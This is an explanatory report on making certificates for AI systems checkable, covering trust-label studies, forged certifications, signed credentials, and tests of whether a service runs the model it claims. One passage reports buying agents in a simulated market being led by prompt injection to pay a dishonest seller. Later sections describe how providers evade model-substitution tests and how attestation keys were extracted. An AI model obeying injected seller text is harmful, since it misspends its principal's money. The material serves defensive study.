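*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did as well as what they said. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much an online bank's adviser should invest. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance, and another had one certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation. A third had an AI adviser with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

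| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The paper's subtitle suggests that verification may be "decisive for investment behavior", and the medians seem to support this, but neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the three AI groups. Individual investments varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,400. With roughly 130 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about

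31,400 × √(2/130) ≈ €3,900.

The verified adviser's lead of €4,350 over the one with no assurance is only 1.1 times that. A gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if verification had no effect. The medians are also less informative than they look. Many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so the median can move a long way if a few people choose a different round sum.

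The adviser's returns mattered much more. Participants rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7 when they learned that it had gained 10% a year and at 3.42 when it had lost 3% a year, although the researchers had told them that the market was partly responsible.

### Why the results differ

One proposed explanation is that labels mainly help systems that people trust moderately. A label can't make people trust a system they already distrust, and it adds little to one they already trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea, which comes from research on website seals in *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024).

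The Swiss results seem to fit, because the label raised trust more for high-stakes uses, where trust started near the middle of the scale, but low-stakes uses started at 67 and so had less room to improve. The label closed a similar share of the gap to 100 in both cases, 18% for high-stakes uses (9.1 of 50.6 points) and 20% for low-stakes uses (6.6 of 33.3 points). The German results fit the idea poorly, since trust in the adviser with no assurance was 3.16 out of 5, close to the middle, yet certification didn't raise it.

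The way the researchers introduced the labels probably explains more. The Swiss participants had just answered questions about the label, including how important its criteria were, and could compare their trust before and after. The German participants each saw only one adviser. The page describing the certified adviser also included a warning that certification didn't ensure the adviser worked correctly. This accurate warning would have given careful readers a reason not to raise their trust.

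Experience with a system can outweigh its label, too. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people who thought the system was certified trusted it about 11% more (3.53 against 3.19). Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and a poor system disappointed people more if it was certified. Using Screener would do little to correct the hospital's trust in it, because the hospital never sees the rejected nurses at work.

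Professionals may read labels more critically, but they can misunderstand them too. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, prototype labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. Participants liked being able to compare models at a glance, but one thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely makes things up, when it meant resistance to manipulated inputs. Nearly half worried that the issuer might be biased or open to bribery. Yet one said that "if it has a university stamp on it, it seems more trustworthy", even though a stamp is easy to copy.

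These studies mostly measure how people react to a mark, not whether they check it. The German experiment, for example, put the name of TÜV's AI.Lab on a fictitious certificate because participants would recognise the name. AI.Lab is a real organisation, but it wasn't yet certifying AI systems, so anyone who had looked into the certificate could have found out that it was fictitious.

### AI agents as buyers

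An AI agent that searches for and compares products could take over some of this work. If the hospital asked one to shortlist recruitment tools, it would read much of each vendor's website as text. The agent might see Orlund's badge only as the words "certified by Orlund", which Pellworth can type without copying a logo.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop, asked AI models from several companies to pick products, and randomly varied features such as price, position on the page and labels. The models tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the shop endorsed. Relying on an endorsement is sensible if the shop awards it honestly, but here the researchers had assigned it at random, so it gave no information about the product.

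Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acting for customers bought from agents acting for businesses. Some businesses claimed awards and certifications they had never received, and others tried prompt injection on the customers' agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was swayed only by the most aggressive injected instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest business under prompt injection. Two small open-weight models did the same, and they also paid that business more when it only made up credentials.

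Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is a poor guide to the agent a hospital would use in December 2026. Neither experiment gave the agents a registry to search, so although false credentials didn't fool Sonnet 4, it couldn't confirm true ones. An agent that ignores all certificates is safe from forged ones, but it also removes an honest vendor's reason to get certified.

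More hopefully, agents could become the first buyers to check every certificate. Suppose the hospital is considering 20 vendors with three marks each, and a careful person needs ten minutes to check a mark. Checking them all would take ten hours, which few purchasing departments would spend. An agent could do it in minutes for every purchase, and repeat it each month to catch certificates that had expired or been revoked.

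Automatic checks can work where people's attention fails. Chrome's users ignored the company name, but Chrome checks the certificate on each visit using fixed rules, so nothing written on a web page can make it accept a bad signature. A language model reading a vendor's page is more like a human visitor, because it forms an impression from whatever the page contains. It might also follow the badge's link to a fake check page and report that the vendor's certification is valid.

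The experiments support the worry more than the hope, at least for agents that see only the seller's claims. The hospital could reduce the risk by having a separate program look up certificates in registries whose addresses the hospital has confirmed itself, and pass only the results to the agent. The shortlist should also show which registry the program searched, which company number it found and what the certificate covers. If it shows only "certified", the hospital's buyer is again relying on a mark without knowing whether anyone checked it.

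## What would make a certificate for an AI system checkable?

The hospital can use a program to check a mark only if the certifier has published something to check it against. A logo alone gives the program nothing to check, and anyone can copy it, so the hospital can only ask Orlund whether Pellworth is a client.

A certificate number under the logo makes that question easier to ask, but a forger can copy the number along with the logo. If Pellworth copies number 4471 from a competitor's certificate and the hospital asks Orlund only whether 4471 is valid, Orlund will truthfully say yes. The number is useful when Orlund also gives the holder's name, the scope and the expiry date.

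Some certifiers give those details only to people who already have the number. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, says certifiers must keep client information confidential and may confirm a certificate only to someone with a legitimate interest. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* lets a certifier and its client agree that anyone who knows the number has such an interest.

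### One registry for every certifier

The hospital can get its answer automatically from a registry, but it first has to find the right one. *Buyer beware!*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, names eight organisations that falsely claim UKAS accreditation or issue certificates with its symbols. One, "UKAS Saibao", claims to be UKAS's Chinese operation. Another claims accreditation from a "United Akkreditering Forum". If a buyer asks such a company where to check its certificates, the company can point to its own registry.

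A single registry that accepts entries only from accredited certifiers would avoid this. IAF's *An End to Fake Certifications!* (2020) announced one called IAF CertSearch, describing it as "a single source of truth". According to Ramaley's *The ISO-Burg*, an article on IAF's news site, by 2024 the registry held roughly half of the 2.4 million certificates that ISO had counted for 16 management standards, and its team was detecting an estimated 20,000 fakes a year.

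In *IAF CertSearch Team Identifies 20,000 Fake or Fraudulent ISO QMS Certs* (Ramaley, 2023), a reader of an earlier article asked how a database of valid certificates could find fake ones. Nigel Johnston, who developed the database, replied that users write to the support team about certificates they can't find, and that the team also does its own research. The team counts companies that still claim a lapsed certification, so the 20,000 include certifications that were once valid. The figure doesn't measure how common fakes are, because nobody checked a random sample. The true number could be much higher, since most people who see a fake certificate never write in, but IAF also had a reason to quote a large number while it was pressing certifiers to take part.

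Ramaley also gives the example of two health ministries in the Middle East. They submitted all their certificates for medical device makers, and only half proved credible. Ramaley doesn't explain how the team judged the other half. If the team doubted every certificate missing from the database, it would have wrongly doubted many genuine ones, because the database was still only half complete years later.

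IAF tried to fill the gaps by making uploads compulsory from October 2024. The Dutch accreditation body had already objected, having concluded that it had no legal basis for making participation a condition of accreditation (RvA, 2024). DAkkS told German certifiers that it wouldn't enforce the rule and that uploading data to a database owned by an American company might break their duty of confidentiality. In a December 2024 comment under the earlier article, Ramaley wrote that CertSearch now held slightly more certificates than ISO's own count, and took this as proof that the rule had worked. Coverage had clearly grown, but the totals could match even if each left out different certificates. As long as German certifiers can lawfully stay out, a missing entry doesn't prove that a certificate is false, and the hospital still has to ask the certifier.

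The gaps are larger for AI. IAF CertSearch covers only management systems, and its operators had no plans to add certificates for products or people. It might confirm Pellworth's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it could not confirm one for Screener. DAkkS also lists ISO/IEC 42001 among particularly sensitive schemes, for which certifiers should consult their clients and the supervisory authorities before publishing anything.

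IAF CertSearch's *Wem gehört die in die Datenbank hochgeladenen Daten?* adds that the operators monitor users and block bulk data collection. This protects clients, but it also prevents the kind of search that exposed Symantec.

### The cloned registry

Fraudsters then copied the registry itself. DAkkS's *Warning* describes a fake CertSearch site almost indistinguishable from the original. IAF hadn't registered similar names or misspellings of its web address, so the fraudsters could. Registering them would have helped, but nobody can buy every plausible variation, so the hospital still has to use an address it has confirmed itself.

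A QR code takes people to whatever web address the vendor supplies. *How to detect a fake certificate from us*, by the small certifier Fertilizer Certification, explains that its certificates have carried QR codes since July 2020 and that a genuine code leads to an address that begins in a particular way. This check works only for readers who know how the address should begin. A forger can print a code that leads to a cloned page, and few people look closely at an address on a phone. A registry reached through a QR code is therefore more convenient but easier to fake than one whose address the buyer already has.

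### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected household devices, uses a QR code linked to a public registry. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, set up the label in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). Manufacturers supply the information in the registry, and an entry can be changed if a security flaw appears after the boxes have been printed.

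More than three years after the government announced the programme, shoppers still can't use it. The FCC paused it in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the testing company that was to lead it, had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and test sites in China. UL stepped down that December (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*, 2026). The FCC named a non-profit, ioXt Alliance, as the new leader in April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026) and added two more organisations in August (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026).

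The FCC wants labels on products in 2027, but according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the security requirements, tests and registry are still unsettled. Comments on the latest proposals are due by 23 December 2026. The FCC's questions include how to display registry information and what to do when an organisation that administers the label withdraws or loses its authority (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). Manufacturers would have to renew every three years, and the FCC may order more frequent checks on baby monitors and home security cameras, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

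The programme therefore has no evidence yet on whether shoppers scan the codes or how soon forgers clone the registry. A Cyber Trust Mark on a camera in a shop this December is almost certainly fake. Screener couldn't qualify in any case, because the label is for consumer devices.

### Germany's signed alternative

DAkkS concluded from the clone that web databases are "a complicated and outdated technology", because a database can't protect the certificate itself from forgery. DAkkS's alternative is the digital accreditation symbol, a digital signature that a certifier adds to its certificates and that also identifies the certifier as accredited.

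If DAkkS had accredited Orlund, Orlund could apply for the symbol. DAkkS would check Orlund's entry in its database and compare the signature on Orlund's application papers with the commercial register. D-Trust, a company that issues digital identities, would then create a key pair and a seal certificate, which links the public key to Orlund and its accreditation number. Orlund could then seal each certificate it issued, as a PDF or in a format that other software can read.

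*Trust Service Practice Statement (TSPS) of DAkkS* (Kuch and Kirmes, 2023) sets out five checks on the seal certificate. The reader's software tests D-Trust's signature on it, checks its dates and checks with D-Trust that it hasn't been revoked. It then follows the chain up to D-Trust's root certificate, much as a browser does with a website. Finally, it looks for a code that stands for accreditation by DAkkS. Without that code, the seal would prove only that the document came from Orlund. The Global Council for Fair Hiring AI would fail this last check because DAkkS never approved it.

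DAkkS has a stake in this argument, since it developed the symbol and decides who may use it. It seems to care more about control than money. DAkkS can revoke a German certifier's seal at any time, whereas a subsidiary of IAF owned CertSearch. DAkkS's *FAQ on the digital accreditation symbol* lists a fee of €469 a year plus tax for each seal, which DAkkS collects for D-Trust, and about €50 for processing an application. A certifier that issues 200 certificates a year would pay less than €3 per certificate.

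Forging the symbol is much harder than imitating a database entry, but the symbol has weaknesses. Browsers can't check it. A PDF reader may reject a genuine seal until the user updates a list of trusted issuers or marks the seal as trustworthy by hand, and a forger could ask users to do the same for a fake seal. D-Trust sends the secret key as a file by email and its PIN by text message, so anyone who gets both can seal documents as Orlund. DigiNotar kept its keys in special hardware, but an intruder still used them.

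The symbol also doesn't show the scope of Orlund's accreditation. If DAkkS restricts that scope, the seal continues to work as before, and a reader has to look up the accreditation number in DAkkS's database to find out what the accreditation covers. This matters because DAkkS's *Incorrect references as a cause of unauthorised use of the accreditation* reports repeated cases of unjustified references to accreditation, some of them apparently honest misunderstandings.

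So the German scheme needs a database too. A signature protects a document that the buyer has, while a database helps a buyer who has seen only a badge or needs to know what has changed since the certifier signed. It is better to have both, and to sign the database's answers as well.

### Two kinds of revocation

If DAkkS revokes Orlund's seal, documents that Orlund sealed earlier still pass the check, with a note about the revocation. This is reasonable for a laboratory report, since a measurement from March doesn't become wrong when the laboratory loses its accreditation in June. But readers take a certificate for Screener to describe the system as it is now.

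Under this rule, the date of sealing also matters. A thief with Orlund's key could set a computer's clock back and produce a document that seems to predate the revocation. A timestamp from an independent service would prevent this, but DAkkS lets the certifier decide whether to add one.

None of this shows whether Orlund has withdrawn Screener's certificate. The seal's status covers Orlund's key, which stays valid when Orlund withdraws a single client's certificate, so the certificate needs its own status.

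### A camera that signed a false picture

On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released software for its Z6III camera with a service that adds Content Credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way to make the camera sign pictures that it hadn't taken.

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane with AI, converted it to Nikon's own file format and transplanted it into a file from a second camera. His first camera then accepted the file in multiple-exposure mode, which combines several exposures into one picture, and signed the result. The false picture had a valid signature, though Horshack hadn't stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

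Nikon suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch, so honest photographers lost their proof too, as DigiNotar's customers had. The pug picture still passed in online checking tools because they didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made them check, the picture failed. Cameras whose owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service could also keep signing pictures.

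A certifier could make the same mistake. DAkkS allows certifiers to seal documents automatically, so Orlund's system could seal invented test results if an employee entered them. A revocation protects the hospital only if the hospital's software checks for it.

### Verifiable Credentials and SCITT

Two sets of technical standards could fill some of these gaps. In May 2025 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed version 2.0 of its Verifiable Credentials standard. It defines a common format for signed statements, with fields for the issuer, the subject, the period of validity and where to check the statement's status. Pellworth would keep the signed statement and give it to the hospital, so Orlund wouldn't have to publish a list of its clients. This would answer most of DAkkS's objection about confidentiality.

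A companion standard handles revocation with a list of ones and zeros. Each certificate has a position in the list, and Orlund changes the zero there to a one when it revokes that certificate. The shortest list the standard allows has 131,072 positions and takes up

131,072 ÷ 8 = 16,384 bytes,

or about as much as a small picture. The hospital downloads the whole list, so Orlund doesn't learn which certificate it is checking. The list itself doesn't identify any clients.

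Anyone can issue a Verifiable Credential, including the Global Council. The standard leaves readers to decide which issuers to trust, so the hospital would still need something like DAkkS's accreditation code.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Its design applies the idea behind website certificate logs to signed statements of any kind. Orlund would submit its signed certificate to a log service, which would check Orlund's identity, add the entry and return a receipt with the same kind of hash-tree proof that website logs use. The receipt would prove that the log already contained the entry, while a website certificate carries only a log operator's promise to add the certificate.

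With a log, Orlund couldn't issue a certificate in secret or quietly replace one, and anyone who stole its key and forged a certificate would leave a trace. If a certificate turned out to be false, Orlund would find it hard to deny having issued it. If its clients wanted confidentiality, Orlund could log only the hash of each certificate, which would let outsiders count the certificates but not read them.

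### A certificate for Screener

If an accreditation body ran a scheme like Germany's, and Orlund added a status list, a log receipt and a short validity period, Orlund's certificate for Screener could have these fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 4471 |
| Issuer | Orlund, with its accreditation number |
| Holder | Pellworth, with its country and company registration number |
| Product | Screener, version 3 |
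| Requirements | Title and edition of the standard |
| Scope | Ranking applications for office jobs |
| Limits | No tests on applications for clinical jobs |
| Audit | Dates, auditors' names, 10 auditor-days of work |
| Audit report | SHA-256 hash of the full report |
| Validity | 2 November 2026 to 31 January 2027 |
| Status | Position 88,213 on Orlund's status list |
| Signature | Orlund's, over all the fields above |
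| Log receipt | Dated proof that the certificate is in a public log |

Pellworth sends the file with its offer on 5 December, and the hospital's software checks it in this order.

1. It tests the signature with Orlund's public key. Until this passes, Pellworth could have written any of the other fields.
2. It follows the chain from Orlund's key to the accreditation body's root certificate, which the hospital installed earlier, and looks for the accreditation code.
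3. It uses the dated log receipt to confirm that Orlund's key was valid when Orlund signed.
4. It compares the period of validity with today's date.
5. It downloads the status list and finds a zero at position 88,213.
6. It compares Pellworth's registration number with the one in the draft contract, which would catch a second company of the same name.
7. It compares the product and scope with what the hospital wants to buy.

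Screener fails the last check because Pellworth is offering version 4 for nursing jobs, while the certificate covers version 3 for office jobs. All the cryptography was correct, so a program that stopped after the fifth check would have reported a valid certificate.

If the hospital had wanted version 3 for office staff, two slower checks would remain. Someone would look up whether Orlund's accreditation covers AI products, then ask Pellworth for the audit report. The hash in the certificate would show whether that report matched the one Orlund had on file, with no exceptions removed.

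Unlike a browser, the software should reject the certificate if it can't reach the status list, because the hospital can wait until Monday to make the purchase.

The 90-day life is a backup for buyers who never check the status list. On average, a withdrawn certificate would still look current to them for 45 days, compared with 18 months if certificates lasted three years. Orlund could sign a new certificate automatically each quarter, without repeating the audit, for as long as the audit remained valid.

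### Six fakes against six designs

The table compares the designs, assuming the buyer makes every check that each design allows. "By asking" means the buyer has to contact the certifier and rely on the certifier to answer carefully.

| Way of faking | Logo | Number | Registry at a known address | QR code to a registry | Signed certificate | Signed, logged, short-lived, with a status list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
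| Copied mark | By asking | By asking | Caught | Caught if the code is genuine | Caught | Caught |
| Invented issuer | Missed | Missed | Caught if only accredited certifiers can add entries | Missed if the issuer runs the page | Caught if the buyer chooses whom to trust | Caught if the buyer chooses whom to trust |
| Undeserved certificate | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Transferred mark | By asking | By asking | Caught if the entry gives the scope | Caught if the entry gives the scope | Wrong version or use caught, swapped model missed | Wrong version or use caught, swapped model missed |
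| Stale mark | By asking | By asking | Caught if the certifier updates it | Caught if the certifier updates it | Expired caught, revoked missed | Caught |
| Fake check page | No page to fake | No page to fake | Caught | Missed unless the buyer reads the address | No page needed | No page needed |

The strongest design stops copying, invented issuers and out-of-date marks. It also makes a fake verification page pointless, because the hospital's own software checks the file. Pellworth could still display a badge without providing the file, so the hospital would need a rule to ignore any badge that comes without one.

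This would not stop an undeserved certificate, but it would leave more evidence of one. The log would give Orlund's accreditation body a full count of Orlund's certificates, and each certificate states the auditor-days spent on it. The body could then check whether Orlund has enough auditors for the work it claims, without a leak like the one at Delve. To assess the Screener certificate on its own, the hospital would still have to read the report and judge the tests.

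A swapped model leaves no such evidence. If Pellworth replaces the model inside Screener and keeps calling it version 3, every check still passes, because Orlund signed a description of the software and the hospital cannot compare that description with what is running on Pellworth's servers.

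## How can a mark be tied to the AI model that is actually running?

Besides a swapped model, Orlund's signed certificate would miss changes to the rest of the system. Pellworth could keep the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, but rewrite the instructions that describe a good applicant. It could also connect the model to a new tool such as web search, or add a filter that drops some applications before the model reads them. Any of these changes could hurt the nurses, and the hospital wouldn't see them because it sends applications over the internet and gets back only a ranking.

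Pellworth might not know about a change either, because a small vendor often rents its model from another company. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 study of resellers, found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models on two sets of test questions. A vendor that bought from this reseller would be deceived along with its customers.

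### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change made after a system goes on sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if the provider sells no further copies. If the hospital makes the modification itself, Article 25 gives it the provider's duties.

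Fixing a spelling mistake in Screener's menus wouldn't count, but offering a tool meant for office hiring to employers who hire nurses would, because it changes the tool's intended purpose. Adding the instruction "prefer applicants with unbroken employment" might well count too. It is only one line long and doesn't change the model's weights, but it could lower the ranking of nurses who took years off to raise children.

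A new model is harder to classify. If Pellworth wrote in its original assessment that it would update the model every quarter within stated limits, it could argue that it had planned the change. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical documentation. Otherwise the classification depends on whether the new model affects compliance, which Pellworth can find out only by testing it. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own systems, so Pellworth would both decide whether to reassess and carry out the reassessment.

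The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, stresses how often AI systems change and says the guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026. Orlund's voluntary certificate needs its own rule about changes. A sensible rule would list the parts that Pellworth may not change without telling Orlund, and the certificate could include a hash of each part.

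### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Orlund could compute the hash of Screener's weight files during the audit and print it in the certificate. Anyone who later received the files could hash them and confirm that no weight had changed. This would catch quantization, a common way to save money by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. A vendor might keep the same name for both versions, but their hashes would differ.

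Two systems running the same weights can still behave differently. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes recording the hash of the weights together with the rules that steer or filter the model's output, the settings for choosing among possible words, the serving code, and the time. Orlund would also have to record Screener's instructions and its list of connected tools.

Even a complete set of hashes describes only files on a disk. It doesn't show that Pellworth's servers loaded those files when the hospital's applications arrived. The hospital needs evidence from the running service, and the service's answers are the easiest to get.

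### Recognising a model by its answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a cheap test of whether a service is running the model it claims to run. A language model usually gives different answers to the same question, so a single answer is weak evidence. The test therefore compares a collection of answers from the service with a collection from a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. Each answer was at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

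The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and computes

difference = matches within the trusted set + matches within the service's set − 2 × matches between the sets,

where each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, but one from each agrees at only 10. The difference is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To see whether 4 could be luck, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles many times and counts how often the piles differ by 4 or more. If that happens in under 5% of the shuffles, the test raises an alarm.

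With a 5% false alarm rate, the test caught a median of 77.4% of quantized and watermarked models. It caught nearly every swap for a different model, but only about three in four swaps within the Llama family, such as a small Llama 3.1 substituted for a large one. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta published. False alarms would explain one or two of these. The others may not be fraud, since a faulty setting also changes the answers. But some services' answers were further from the real model's than a different model's would have been.

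*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. When the provider used a quantized model for only 20% of requests, the chance of an alarm fell to about 5%, the same as for an honest provider. For smaller models, the test usually missed quantization even when the provider used it for every request, so the 77.4% median is a poor guide to individual cases. Programs trained on 10,000 sample texts per model did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. Asking a model what it is doesn't work either, because the provider can instruct it to give another name.

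Comparing log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, works better. But the tester needs a copy of the real model, and in March 2025 four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues checked didn't offer log-probabilities. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed to catch partial substitution:

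m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q),

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and δ is the risk of missing it that the tester accepts. The formula follows from the chance that m queries in a row reveal nothing, which is (1 − εq)^m, or roughly e^(−εqm). Suppose the substitute gives itself away in 30% of its answers and the tester accepts a 5% risk. If the provider substitutes 20% of requests, the tester needs about 50 queries. If it substitutes 1%, the tester needs about 1,000. In practice the numbers are higher, because honest services sometimes look guilty. Two identical honest runs in the same study set off the alarm up to 3% of the time.

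Answers from the same model often differ for honest reasons. A language model served over the internet can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is set to always pick the most likely token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Providers also add hidden instructions and settings. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish hidden settings from partial model substitution by looking for individual odd answers. A hidden setting tends to shift all the answers a little, while partial substitution mixes a few strange answers into a normal set.

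A provider that cooperates can supply better evidence. In *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's experiments, the fingerprints revealed every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. The checker needs the model's weights to rerun the calculation, so the hospital couldn't do this, but Orlund could if Pellworth let it keep a copy of them.

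Orlund could also have Screener rank a few hundred invented applications during the audit, save the rankings, and resubmit the applications every month through an ordinary customer account. A different ranking would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was worse for the nurses. Orlund would need to replace the invented applications from time to time, because Pellworth's software could learn to recognise them.

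### A statement signed by the chip

Remote attestation checks the computer that produces the model's answers, rather than the answers themselves. It is unrelated to an auditor's attestation, except that both are signed statements. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Phones use something similar to protect fingerprint data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can check what is running inside.

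1. The sealed area starts up from a software package, and the processor hashes everything it loads.
2. The software inside creates a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one to itself.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the hashes and the new public key, using a secret key that the manufacturer controls.
4. The user's software tests that signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
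5. If both match, the user encrypts data with the new public key, so that only the approved software can read it.

The hashes are of little use unless someone has examined the software they were computed from. Schnabl and colleagues therefore publish the software and its build instructions, so that anyone can rebuild the package and get the same hash.

The design uses this process for both the audit and everyday use. The auditor loads an encrypted test into the sealed area and the developer loads encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's secrets. The software runs the test, and the processor signs a statement that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. This statement goes into a public transparency log. Later, when a customer uses the model, the software in the sealed area hashes the weights again and does not run the model if the hash differs from the one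 in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the weights and the audit score.

Orlund's certificate lacks this link. If Screener ran this way, Pellworth couldn't swap the model without stopping the service or producing statements with the wrong hash. Keeping the test secret also stops Pellworth from training Screener to pass it. Pellworth could still drop applications before they reached the sealed area, but a hospital that sent 400 applications and got back 350 signed statements would notice.

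The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits, on ordinary processors because the system they used couldn't include graphics chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure leaves out the sealed area, which more than doubles the cost. The quantized model also answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version.

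Newer graphics chips have sealed areas of their own, which removes most of the slowdown. On Nvidia's H100 chip, Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3% in total output with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a loss of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Availability is a bigger obstacle. When *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which rent out models over the internet, neither offered such statements to customers. If Pellworth rents its model from either, it has no statement to pass on to the hospital.

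### Forging the chip's statement

The scheme depends on the manufacturer's keys staying secret. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.Fail, in which researchers with physical access to servers recorded the traffic between processor and memory and extracted signing keys from fully updated machines with Intel and AMD processors. They also showed how someone with these keys could defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips and run AI models outside any sealed area. Two attacks on servers with older memory had appeared weeks earlier.

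Anyone who holds such a key can sign a statement that a computer is running approved software when it is running something else. The signature would be valid, as the signatures on DigiNotar's false website certificates were.

The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, built their device from cheap standard parts. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD don't intend to release fixes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's paper on the H100 lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as a threat its protection doesn't cover.

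This position makes sense for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and relies on that company's physical security, but much less for certification, where whoever has physical access may have a reason to cheat. If Pellworth owns the servers, it can open them whenever it likes. Orlund could require Screener to run in a data centre owned by a company with no stake in the certificate, but the hospital would then have to trust that company too.

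### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It is a file showing that a stated calculation gave a stated result, without revealing the secret numbers used. Pellworth would first publish a commitment to Screener's weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them, much like a hash. Pellworth could then prove that the committed weights produced a given score for a given application.

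Most of a language model's computation is multiplying grids of numbers, and a method the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s can check such a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose Pellworth claims that the grid A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the grid B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the grid C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies B by them to get (17, 23). Multiplying A by this result gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the original pair also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If Pellworth had written 51 instead of 50, C would have given (63, 145), and the claim would have failed.

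The check saves no multiplications on grids this small, but for grids with 4,000 rows and columns it takes 48 million, compared with 64 billion for the ordinary method. A wrong answer can pass the check if the random numbers happen to hide the error, so the checker picks them from a very large range. Modern proofs use more elaborate random checks on numbers that the prover has committed to but not shown.

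*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test results. The developer runs the model on a test set and makes a proof for each answer, all tied to the same hash of the weights. Together the proofs establish the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it. South and colleagues mention CV screeners as a case where this would help, since outsiders often cannot test them.

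The method worked on small models. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) for a language model with 250,000 weights, which was tiny even then. A test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken about 32 days if the proofs ran one after another.

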